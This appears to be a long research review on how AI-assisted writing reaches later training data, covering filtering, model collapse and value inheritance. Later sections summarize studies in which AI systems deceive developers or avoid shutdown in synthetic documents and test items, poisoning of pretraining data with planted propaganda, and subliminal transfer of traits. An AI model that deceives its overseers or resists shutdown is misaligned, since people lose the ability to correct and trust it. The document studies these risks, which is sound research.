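A change at a single company can alter the measured amount of AI text even if its customers use AI as much as before. In a study by He and Govindan, AI-dominated sites rose from 2.0% of sites first archived in late 2022 to 25.0% of those first archived in early 2025. The share then dipped and was 20.9% in early 2026. They suspect the dip occurred because their detector missed text from newer models. Using Pangram throughout would have avoided the problem, but it costs over $100,000 for 100,000 sites, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

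The test sites show what a builder can produce but not what its customers publish. According to Shopifreaks' *Wix's first State of Websites report finds AI halved site-build time* (2026), Wix reports that most users of its AI builder still edit details such as text and images by hand. It gives no figure for how many words they change. No one has published the share of new web pages made with such builders.

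The share of AI-generated posts varies greatly between social networks. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports Pangram's analysis of about a million posts that users of its browser extension had scanned since April 2026. Overall, 13.8% of the posts were flagged as AI-generated. LinkedIn supplied a third of all the posts but 62% of the flagged ones, which implies that about a quarter of LinkedIn posts were flagged. Among LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words, the share was over 40%. Reddit's overall share was only 4.4%, mostly because people there write so many replies, 98.1% of which were human-written.

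These figures describe what the extension's users saw, and people who install an AI detector may not have typical feeds. Pangram also sells the detector, and it skipped posts of 50 words or fewer, which are common on social networks. Still, the gap between LinkedIn and Reddit is probably too large to result from these problems.

The AI writing button built into LinkedIn at the time may not explain the difference. In June 2025, LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said that the tool was less popular than expected (Shibu, 2025, *LinkedIn's AI Writing Tool Isn't as 'Popular' as the CEO Thought*). Members were avoiding it because they did not want their posts to sound AI-written. Unless that changed within a year, much of the AI text on LinkedIn came from outside chatbots, and removing the button would have had little effect on it.

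Change.org is the opposite case, because its own tool came to write most of the petitions there. But Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions over three years, which is only about 0.1% of the number of pages with enough text to analyze in an average crawl, so a large, well-measured effect on one site can be invisible in statistics for the whole web.

### A rough calculation of what a default could add

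Without direct measurements, simple accounting can at least show which quantities matter. If a platform turns on a drafting tool by default, the machine share of new public text changes by roughly

change in machine share = w × Δu × m × (1 − s)

The machine share here is the fraction of words that models wrote. In the formula, w is the platform's share of all new public text, and Δu is the rise in the fraction of the platform's texts that use the tool. The fraction of words in those texts that the model writes is m, and s is the fraction of the added use that replaces an outside chatbot.

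This example assumes w = 0.2, Δu = 0.33, m = 0.7 and s = 0.3. None of these values comes from a measured default. The platform publishes 20% of new text, and the default leads writers to use the tool for an additional third of that text, or 6.6% of all new text. Models write 70% of the words in it, or 4.6% of all new words. A chatbot would have written 30% of those words anyway, so the machine-written share of new text rises by about 3.2 percentage points.

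The result depends heavily on the inputs, as these equally hypothetical cases show.

| Case | w | Δu | m | s | Rise in machine share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Short suggestions instead of full drafts | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Most users would have used a chatbot | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weak default | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
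| Platform with 0.1% of new text | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The formula multiplies its terms, so a small value for any one of them makes the whole effect small. LinkedIn's experience suggests that s could be high where people already use chatbots. A w of 0.2 is high for any single company, and more realistic if many platforms adopt the same default at once.

The 3.2-point figure can't be compared directly with the prevalence studies, because they count pages that contain AI text rather than words. Leaving out m gives the equivalent for pages, a rise of about 4.6 points in the share of new pages that contain AI text. The rise across a whole crawl would be smaller, about 1.5 points if a third of its pages were new since the change. Visokay and colleagues measured a rise of 8.1 points a year from all causes, so it would be very hard to isolate the default's effect without a comparison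 group.

The formula also assumes that people publish the same amount of text either way. But the invitation that Wiles and Horton studied led employers to publish 20% more job posts. If the default in the example had a similar effect, the platform's extra posts would add 4% to all new text. If models wrote 70% of the words in those extra posts and a third of the words in all other text, the machine share would rise by roughly another 1.4 percentage points.

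The value of w also depends on which text is being measured. For Gmail's new drafting default it is essentially zero, because private email does not enter public crawls. Social networks fall in between. Anyone may be able to read a post, but crawlers cannot reach pages behind logins or on sites that block them, which excludes many of the major platforms. A default on such a network could noticeably lower the human share of what people read while hardly changing the crawls. Text from a website builder is much more likely to be both read by people and crawled.

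## How coauthored text reaches later models and what repetition does

Text that people write with AI can reach a later model through public crawls, archives that platforms license, posts that a platform uses for its own models, and records of which suggestions people accept. Developers then filter out most of what they collect, usually for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. If models trained on the remaining text write much of the next corpus, small effects could build up. Researchers have detailed theories of this repetition but have tested it mostly with small models.

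### Routes into training data

The best-documented route into training data is the public web crawl. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced one machine-generated page from a website into FineWeb, an open training corpus that draws on Common Crawl snapshots up to June 2025. The page came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. Its timestamp in FineWeb matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. One sentence on the page ended "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", yet FineWeb's language filter rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985. Coauthored text that makes sense should get into the corpus more easily.

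Site owners can reduce how much of their text reaches later models by asking crawlers to stay away. Between 2023 and 2024, they fully restricted at least 28% of the most actively maintained sources in the C4 corpus, but only about 5% of all its text. If developers respect such requests, crawls lose carefully edited sites faster than neglected ones, and the share of AI text in what remains may rise.

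Licensing gives developers text that crawlers cannot easily reach. Reddit, for example, agreed in 2024 to supply its posts to Google and later to OpenAI. Some platforms also train their own models on what users post. LinkedIn introduced a setting in 2024 that permits this by default, and in November 2025 extended it to members in the EU and the United Kingdom. Members can switch it off, but this does not undo earlier training. Such a platform can therefore have two defaults that reinforce each other, one that encourages AI drafting and one that sends the drafts into training.

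Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) roughly estimated that Facebook posts contained 140 trillion tokens and Gmail about 400 trillion, when the largest training sets had around 15 trillion. It described such private data as off limits to responsible companies. Google said in November 2025 that it does not train Gemini on Gmail messages, although it had trained the much smaller Smart Compose on them.

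Companies rarely publish their training corpora, but a model's behavior gives some clues about what they contain. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the previous year. The comments were newer than its training data, so it must have learned the writers' habits from other texts. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, identified none of the accounts that were posting in a forum for the first time. These results are good evidence that Reddit posts end up in training data, but they cannot show whether the posts came from a crawl, a license or copies on other sites.

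Companies can train models on records of which suggestions users accept, even if the text is never published. In September 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor described retraining its completion model on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. A private email tool could use the same method, so a default that adds almost nothing to the public web could still influence a later model. But acceptance is a weaker sign of approval when the software writes the draft in advance, because someone who clicks "send" may have been in a hurry.

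### What filtering removes

A typical pipeline first identifies each page's language and discards very short pages. It then applies simple rules about form, removes duplicates and often scores the remaining pages for quality. He and Govindan used several of these steps to prepare pages for their detector, including the quality rules from the Dolma corpus. Those rules drop lines that do not end in punctuation and reject pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points.

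Of 50.3 million pages archived between 2020 and July 2026, 32.0% had at least 200 tokens of English text. Applying the Dolma rules reduced this to 27.1%, and removing pages that mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the same site reduced it to 20.7%. Even after this filtering, a fifth of the remaining sites from 2026 were mostly machine-written. Language models write complete, punctuated sentences, which is what the rules test for. Dropping short pages may even raise the AI share, as it does in the prevalence estimates.

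Deduplication does not help much either. It removes passages that share long strings of words, but the petitions and essays became alike mainly in meaning or style, so it would keep many differently worded drafts of the same argument.

Quality scoring could raise or lower the human share. A developer who favors well-linked sites would pick up less AI text, since Visokay and colleagues find that the gap between central and peripheral sites remains after adjusting for language, length and type of address. But classifiers that score the text itself may give higher scores to writing in the style of models. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) applied two such classifiers to social media comments by people and by models. Both tended to score structured, knowledge-rich text above realistic social media talk, whoever wrote it. A button that turns a casual remark into a tidy, informative post might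 therefore improve the post's chances of entering a training set, though no one seems to have tested this directly.

### Why lightly edited text is hard to classify

A developer who wants only human writing could add a detector to the pipeline. Detectors now work well on text that is entirely human or entirely machine-made, but coauthored text is harder to classify. Desai and colleagues tested detection on 860 documents, sorted by who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose. The table shows how often two of the models gave the right answer.

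| Type of text | Prose: Fable 5.2 | Prose: Opus 5.5 | Ideas: Fable 5.2 | Ideas: Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas and prose | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| AI ideas, human prose | 100% | 100% | 98% | 64% |
| AI ideas and prose | 96.5% | 95.8% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 81.2% | 77.5% | 99.3% | 95.9% |

Most text from rewriting tools belongs in the last row, where the models misjudged the prose about a fifth of the time. This is partly because the benchmarks count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even though the model changed a median of only 2% of the words in the lightest edits of one benchmark. The commercial detector Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so it would label many of the same documents human. Better accuracy can't settle which label is right, because the labels depend on different definitions.

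Dates can also mislead a detector. When Opus 5.5 reasoned that a text must be older than language models because of a date in it, its accuracy on texts with human ideas in AI prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. A site owner who has a model polish pages from 2015 would produce this kind of text if the pages kept their original dates.

The row for AI ideas in human prose matters because writers in the interviews by Bhat and colleagues took topics from the assistant and developed them in their own words. A prose detector would correctly classify the result as human, so a filter based on it would let the model's choice of topics through. Fable 5.2 recognized such ideas well, but Gemini 4 Argon, another leading model, recognized only 30% of them.

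Checking whole websites is more reliable but reveals less about coauthorship. He and Govindan designed their method to count human-written sites as human even after a model has polished the text. When they had models polish 328 such sites, the method flagged only one to three of them in each trial. A developer who used it to clean a crawl would remove content farms and keep almost everything that people wrote with a rewriting tool.

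Cost is another obstacle. At the prices Desai and colleagues give, classifying 1,000 documents costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. One English web corpus, which *Gaperon* (2025) used for a set of open English and French models, has 6.5 billion documents. Checking them all would cost about $175 million with GPT-6.1 Sol or $2.4 billion with Pangram. *Gaperon* reports that scoring the same corpus with a small quality classifier took about 2,800 hours on one graphics processor. A developer could train an equally small detector, but would have to accept more errors, especially on edited text.

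### AI text that developers add on purpose

Some developers of open training sets deliberately add machine-written text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a set of Portuguese models, reports generating 11.2 million texts with about 9.3 billion tokens to fill gaps where web text was scarce or poor. The texts include blog posts, tutorials, short stories and invented email exchanges. Other developers have models rewrite existing pages. Standard filtering discards much of the web, and *RePro* (2025) describes a way to train a model to "recycle" web text for pretraining while staying faithful to the original. A page that a person wrote alone can become coauthored after the crawl, without the writer's knowledge.

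Developers also use models to judge which human text is good enough to train on. For *Gaperon*, developers trained a small classifier on quality labels that a model had generated, then selected the top 10% of documents, or 651 billion tokens. Even if people wrote all of the selected text, the selection reflects what a model rated as good writing. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, filters web pages more lightly, using a quality classifier with an extremely low threshold to remove only very noisy text.

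These choices make it harder to estimate how much a writing tool's default affects later models. Developers can easily count, select and remove the synthetic text they add, but coauthored text from the web is unlabeled and reflects the design of whichever tools people used. A developer may welcome synthetic text while trying to avoid coauthored text.

### The model-collapse debate

Model collapse is a decline in models trained on earlier models' output. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two stages. Models first lose rare content, and later their output shrinks to a narrow range unlike the original data. Shumailov and colleagues made this distinction in the 2024 paper that brought model collapse to wide attention.

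Later theory also covers models that still improve, but more slowly. Normally, a model's error falls at a predictable rate as its training data grows. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) treats collapse as a change in that rate, and reports experiments with arithmetic and the language model Llama 2. *Context Collapse* attributes the strongest version of the claim to Dohmatob and colleagues: as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data grows.

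Much of the disagreement comes down to whether new text replaces the old text or joins it. A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a model learns only one number, the average of its training text, and each new batch of text has a random error with variance σ². If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up:

variance after n generations = n × σ²

If every batch joins the earlier ones, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the corpus, so its error counts for much less:

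variance after n generations = σ² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 generations, the variance is 100σ² with replacement and 1.63σ² with accumulation, and with accumulation it never exceeds 1.65σ². According to Zhang, Wei and Zhang's *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that accumulating data can also prevent collapse in more realistic models. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) tested the idea with a GPT-2 model. The model changed little when each round's synthetic documents were added to all the earlier data. It also remained stable when each round added the same amount of new human text but a growing amount of synthetic text.

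Newer proofs of collapse mostly concern pure replacement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves one for data that follow a bell curve. It measures the distance between the original data and the model's output on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After T generations, the expected distance is at least

1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn))

where d measures the complexity of the data and n is the sample size. With a complexity of 1,000 and a million samples, this minimum is only 0.00025 after 10 generations but 0.92 after 1,000. Collapse is then inevitable in the long run, but the theorem alone gives little reason to expect it within a few model releases. *The Deterministic Horizon* adds that keeping even 1% real data changes the picture.

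The largest experiment covered here suggests that a single round of synthetic data can help more than it harms. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Given enough data, models trained on about one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds natural text reached the same accuracy at predicting text several times faster than with natural text alone. Invented textbook-style material did worse and showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. However, developers choose such data carefully, while coauthored text on the web comes from many tools and many rounds.

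Kang and colleagues also found that the range of word sequences in synthetic text shrinks, even in mixtures that help overall. The two sides of the debate therefore partly measure different things. A model can predict typical text as well as before while losing rare phrases and unusual views, which contribute little to an average. *Context Collapse* mentions a related complaint that researchers use "model collapse" for several distinct failures. For coauthored text, a loss of variety or a shift in stance seems a more plausible risk than a model that stops working.

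### How rare forms disappear by chance

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, separates the effects of chance on a body of text from the effects of choices made by people and algorithms. His models predict each word from the two or so words before it, using counts from the current text. They are far simpler than modern language models, but he can calculate their long-run behavior exactly.

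If a word makes up a fraction p of the text, the chance that it is missing from a new batch of M words is

(1 − p)^M

A word that occurs on average once in a million words has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a batch of one million. In a batch of 10 million, the chance falls to about 0.005%, and in a web-scale corpus of trillions of words it is practically zero. But even a corpus that large has much rarer phrases that occur only once or twice, and these are about as likely to be lost as the rare word in the batch of one million.

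On average, chance leaves a rare word's count unchanged, but the count rises and falls from one generation to the next, and a word that reaches zero cannot return. If a word fills k of the M places in the text, its probability of eventually disappearing is 1 − k/M. Replacing only part of the text each time delays the loss but does not change that probability. A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in one generation if the whole text is replaced and about 19% if a quarter of it is.

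Riis also ran the process on fiction by Arthur Conan Doyle, about 4 million words with 55,000 distinct ones. After 12 generations of full replacement, 47% of the distinct words and 21% of the three-word sequences survived. When only a quarter of the text was replaced in each generation, 86% of the words and 72% of the sequences survived. Phrases disappear faster than words because every word in them must survive, and in the right order. The generator then uses shorter and more common patterns, so the prose becomes more generic. The loss is sometimes useful. In a small test with Jane Austen's novels, the process removed rare spelling variants, though it also removed rare legitimate words.

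Riis starts with a fixed human text and adds no new human writing, but on the real web people keep publishing and can bring back a word that models have stopped using. His result that nearly every rare form eventually disappears therefore isn't a forecast for the web, though it does explain why a steady supply of human text matters more for unusual phrases than for common ones.

### Selection by writers, publishers and search engines

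People and software select text in ways that are not random. Writers accept some suggestions and reject others, editors and moderators choose what to publish, and search engines determine what people see. Riis models this selection with generators that look several words ahead and favor continuations that are likely to remain acceptable.

The outcome depends on what the selection rewards. If the generators publish text like what is already in circulation, the public record becomes so shallow that looking ahead no longer helps, and a model with a memory of only a few words could reproduce all the record's patterns. If publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty, longer patterns can survive indefinitely. In one exact calculation with five symbols and two steps of lookahead, Riis measured the structure that a short-memory model would miss. Out of a possible 4.64 bits, it fell to almost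 zero with imitation and settled at 2.57 bits with a quality standard.

Computer code is close to the favorable case because programmers can test whether it works, which isn't possible for most prose. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees kept a suggestion because it "wasn't wrong", a standard that almost any fluent sentence meets. Keeping suggestions on that basis probably does little to preserve unusual arguments. Writers who edit heavily or reject generic wording do more to preserve them.

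Search ranking can favor AI text too. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5-nano to combine the top search results for 1,000 questions into new articles optimized for search. When these articles made up half of the available documents, they took 68% of the top ten places with a standard ranking formula and 76% with a language model as the ranker. When they made up two-thirds, they took about 80% with either ranking method. Answers to the questions stayed about as accurate, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

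The experiment probably overstates the advantage of typical AI text because its articles drew on pages that already ranked well. He and Govindan found that machine-written sites ranked slightly lower than others on the real Bing. Yu and colleagues studied search rather than training, but a chatbot that looks up web pages can repeat AI text without retraining, and people who copy its answers may put that text back on the web.

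In Riis's last theorem, a later model that learns by predicting the next word moves toward the word frequencies of the public record, as far as its design allows. It cannot recover options that nobody published. If people post only finished answers, for example, the model can learn to imitate them but has fewer examples of the failed attempts and corrections behind them. The theorem covers only training on text. Later training on human ratings or tests of correctness can move a model away from the public record.

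### When human curation backfires

Earlier theory shows that a model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually moves toward users' preferences if they pick what they like from each round. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail when several models train on one another's text.

In their setup, two models repeatedly train on a mixture of real data, unselected model output and output that people have chosen. If a user sees K options and values option s at r_s, the chance of choosing it is

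P(s) = e^(r_s) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + … + e^(r_K))

When two options differ in value by 1, the user picks the better one 73% of the time. This reasonably describes someone choosing between suggested sentences, but many writing tools offer only one suggestion to accept or ignore.

Selection can backfire because each model's users have their own preferences. Suppose the users of a marketing tool choose enthusiastic wording, and a company that makes a tool for medical writers trains on the published results. The medical model then learns from choices its own users didn't make. Its output can in turn affect the marketing model, so extra selection for one model may eventually harm either.

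Zhang and colleagues tested this with two image generators, one whose simulated users preferred warm colors and one whose users preferred cool ones. Half of the training data was real at the start. Adding more selected images to the warm model's training raised its score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it in a setting with a larger share. In a mathematical experiment, selecting data for one model could also lower the other's score when the two influenced each other strongly.

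Zhang and colleagues also give a small worked example in which selection backfires even though the selected data lean in a good direction. This example is less convincing because repeated training would not converge with the numbers they use. One kind of error grows about 1.6-fold with each full cycle between the two models.

The evidence for text is weak. In one experiment, one small language model learned to summarize long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, with each training only on data from the other's task. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed. The experiment used no real data, and the two tasks had little in common, so it provides little evidence about writing tools that handle similar requests. Acceptance records from one company's users could mislead another company's model, but this remains mostly theoretical.

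### How a constant slant could build up

The same kind of loop can be written for one measurable trait, such as the percentage of texts on an issue that favor a proposal. Call the trait's value in human writing v_human and its value in the current model v. Suppose the model's published text has the value v + b, where b is a constant slant that the model adds, and the next model learns the average of its training text. If h is the human share of that text, then

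v(next) = h × v_human + (1 − h) × (v + b)

The loop comes to rest when v(next) equals v. Putting v on both sides and collecting the terms gives h × v = h × v_human + (1 − h) × b, so

resting value of v = v_human + b × (1 − h) / h

The offset from human writing is therefore b multiplied by the ratio of machine text to human text.

| Human share h | Offset after one generation | Resting offset | Generations to reach 95% of it |
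|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25b | b/3 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50b | b | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75b | 3b | 11 |

If the slant is 4 percentage points, the resting offset is about 1.3 points at a human share of 75%, 4 points at 50% and 12 points at 25%. The same drop in human share increases the offset more when the share is already low. A fall in h from 0.75 to 0.65 adds about 0.2b to the offset, while a fall from 0.35 to 0.25 adds 1.1b. The web's present human share, measured in pages, is close to the top row, but a developer's filtered corpus may have a different share.

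This is an illustration, and no one has measured such a loop in commercial models. The nearest theoretical support is a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, who proved that if the share of real data stays above a threshold, a model's final score differs from the score of a model trained only on real data by at most a constant times the share of synthetic data. The formula here fits that pattern, but the theorem does not prove that it holds for language models.

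The recursion assumes that h and b stay the same, that all models lean the same way and that each model reproduces the average of its corpus. If different companies' models lean in opposite directions, much of the slant cancels out. The recursion also assumes a steady supply of new human text. If machine text is only added to one original batch of human writing, the offset after n generations is b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is about 4.2b after 100 generations and still rising. Accumulation keeps random errors small, as in the earlier example, but it only slows the growth of a consistent slant.

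Filtering changes the ratio of machine to human text. Suppose half the text is machine-written, and a detector removes 72% of the machine text and 4.5% of the human text. The resting offset then falls from b to about 0.29b. If the machine text is mostly lightly edited and the detector catches only 20% of it, the offset is still 0.84b. A quality filter that keeps machine text twice as often as human text would double the offset to 2b.

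Corrective post-training can stop the build-up. The recursion assumes that each model adds b to whatever it learned, but if developers train every model toward the same fixed target, its output no longer depends on v. With a target of v_human + b, the offset in the next pretrained model is (1 − h) × b, which is at most b however many generations follow. At a human share of 25%, the offset is 0.75b instead of 3b. If the target equals the human value, the offset disappears, provided the correction carries over to the texts people publish.

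The assumption that v_human stays fixed may be the weakest, because slanted assistants shifted their users' opinions in experiments, at least for a short time. If that shift lasted and people moved a tenth of the way toward the model's value in each generation, then at a human share of 50%, human and machine writing would both drift in the same direction by about 0.08b per generation, without settling.

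## What later models' values could inherit

The slant in the recursion above could be a political stance or a moral priority. If it is, writing tools might pass the values of current models on to later ones. This argument rests on three premises:

1. Coauthored text expresses different values from the text the same people would have written alone.
2. Pretraining on coauthored text changes a model's values.
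3. Post-training does not erase the change.

The effects of each step multiply, so one weak step makes the total effect small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing tools raise the share of texts favoring a proposal by 10 percentage points, a model trained on those texts takes on half of that shift, and a fifth of that half survives post-training. The finished model then shifts by one point. Researchers have tested each step separately, mostly with different kinds of text. No published experiment seems to have followed one slant from a writing tool through pretraining to a finished model.

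### Values in coauthored text

The clearest differences are in stance. Deliberately slanted assistants shifted what people argued, and heavy users of an ordinary assistant wrote more essays that took no side. Abdulhai and colleagues also found differences in real peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. An earlier analysis had concluded that models wrote or heavily edited 21% of those reviews. On average, the AI reviews gave scores one point higher. They put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work and use it at scale. These differences in priorities are closer to differences in values than a change in vocabulary would be. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have had different criteria.

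The direction of such changes matters as much to a later model as their size, because changes in random directions mostly cancel out across a large corpus. Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI revisions of the 86 student essays with the students' own revisions after expert feedback. The students made small changes in different directions. Models from three companies, given the same feedback, made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction in embedding space, into a region with no human essays. Some of this shared shift may be stylistic.

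The evidence on moral and cultural content is thinner. Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as tradition and power, and the Indians and Americans differed on eight of them. But the questionnaire measured the participants' own values, so it can't show whether AI suggestions changed the values their essays expressed. In a preliminary check, the model made Western suggestions by default but switched to Indian ones once the text included some Indian context. Its cultural influence may therefore be strongest before the writer has typed much.

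Some research on convergence, such as Kosch and colleagues' study of conference papers, measured only style, and the Change.org study did not separate style from content. The first premise therefore has good support for drafts on disputed questions, but nobody has measured how the values in public coauthored text as a whole differ from those its writers would have expressed alone.

Comparing assisted with unassisted writing could also miss part of the effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities toward a personal focus. If the shift lasted, it would also appear in text people wrote without help.

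### Pretraining on text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the second premise. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text.

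One model received ordinary data. For another, Tice and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to remove text about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two received ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, including invented news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

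The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users intended, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalize. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

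| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary data only weakly preferred the better action. Adding documents about badly behaved AI brought it to about the level of guessing on the questions those documents covered and changed nothing on the held-back questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect, which extended to the held-back questions.

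All four models then went through the same post-training. They first learned to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones (direct preference optimization, or DPO). With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI. Most of the benefit survived post-training, as the gap between the two models narrowed from 36 points to 25.

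The harmful effect disappeared after post-training. The model whose training data included documents about badly behaved AI then chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. If so, the finished model could even have the opposite slant from its pretraining text.

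A little text can also have a large effect if it comes late in training. In another version of the experiment, Tice and colleagues added the documents about well-behaved AI only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, and they made up about 0.1% of all the training text. After post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. Developers usually save text they consider high-quality for the late stages, so coauthored text would matter more if quality filters favored it.

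These experiments differ greatly from ordinary assisted prose. Both the documents and the test were about how AI assistants behave. Each covered question also had more than 2,800 documents about good behavior, which included the reasons for the choice. A petition about a bus route contains nothing comparable, even if a model wrote every word. The results apply most directly to coauthored text about AI, such as an article about chatbots that a chatbot helped write. AI may be a common subject on the web, since the block list flagged 9.3% of the data, though the list also caught other material.

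### Evidence from other kinds of text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied ordinary text. They took samples from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which have mostly separate corpora. For eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare, they scored each corpus as

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

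where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. They also measured each model's stance by asking it about 239 policy statements, with 2,160 answers per statement. The stances of models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3 the correlation was already 0.92 before post-training.

This fits the second premise but doesn't establish it, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. Each correlation rests on only eight issues. The pretraining corpora's stances also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well as its own. This similarity suggests that ordinary filtering leaves the political direction of web text largely unchanged, so it might not remove a slant that entered through coauthored text.

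*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes a small experiment that further pretrained the model Qwen2.5-7B on long prose about decisions that affect people, the natural world and AI. In 40 scenarios whose framing invited the model to betray one of these three parties, it found the option that protected all of them 22 times before this training and 33 times after it. A version trained on the same amount of similar prose without the welfare content did so 17 times, so the content seems to have mattered, not just the careful style. However, the comparison used one model and one training run, and the welfare content was far more concentrated than it is in coauthored text on the web.

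*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested text that someone could plant on the web to influence models. The text shifted models of every size tested, even when it wasn't formatted as a chat. Plain web text can therefore change a model's output, though most users of a writing tool, unlike propagandists, don't repeat a message on purpose.

### How early traits form

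A model seems to acquire the basis for many traits very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined four traits in saved versions of OLMo 3: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), impoliteness and humor. They had the model write both as a character with the trait and as its opposite, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The "persona vector" for a trait is then

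average activations with the trait − average activations with its opposite

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should make the trait stronger. In OLMo 3, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early versions of the model also strengthened the traits in the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced the model's internal representation of those traits. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

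The traits developed at different speeds. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor barely worked by the end of pretraining. The vectors also kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector, and the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell during DPO. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that moral concepts emerge in pretraining and that post-training selectively rewires them.

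These results make inheritance from pretraining plausible, but they don't measure it. A model needs some representation of sycophancy to write a sycophantic character in a story, even if it never flatters a user. Because the representations form early, from a small part of the corpus, a moderate increase in coauthored text would more likely change how strongly a model shows a trait than create a new one.

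### Subliminal learning

Models can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes said it was the cat.

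Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared origin. Suppose a teacher and student start with identical parameters, and a small change to the teacher's parameters makes it prefer cats. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's parameters in roughly the same direction. Those parameters also produce its answers about animals, so the student comes to prefer cats too. A student that starts with different parameters may not need the same internal changes to produce the same numbers, and they found no transfer between models with separate origins.

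Later work suggests that a shared origin makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, and counted the runs in which the student's preference was stronger than every control's.

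| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The rise is in the probability of naming the target animal. The medians exclude runs that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect without a shared origin is even smaller than the medians show.

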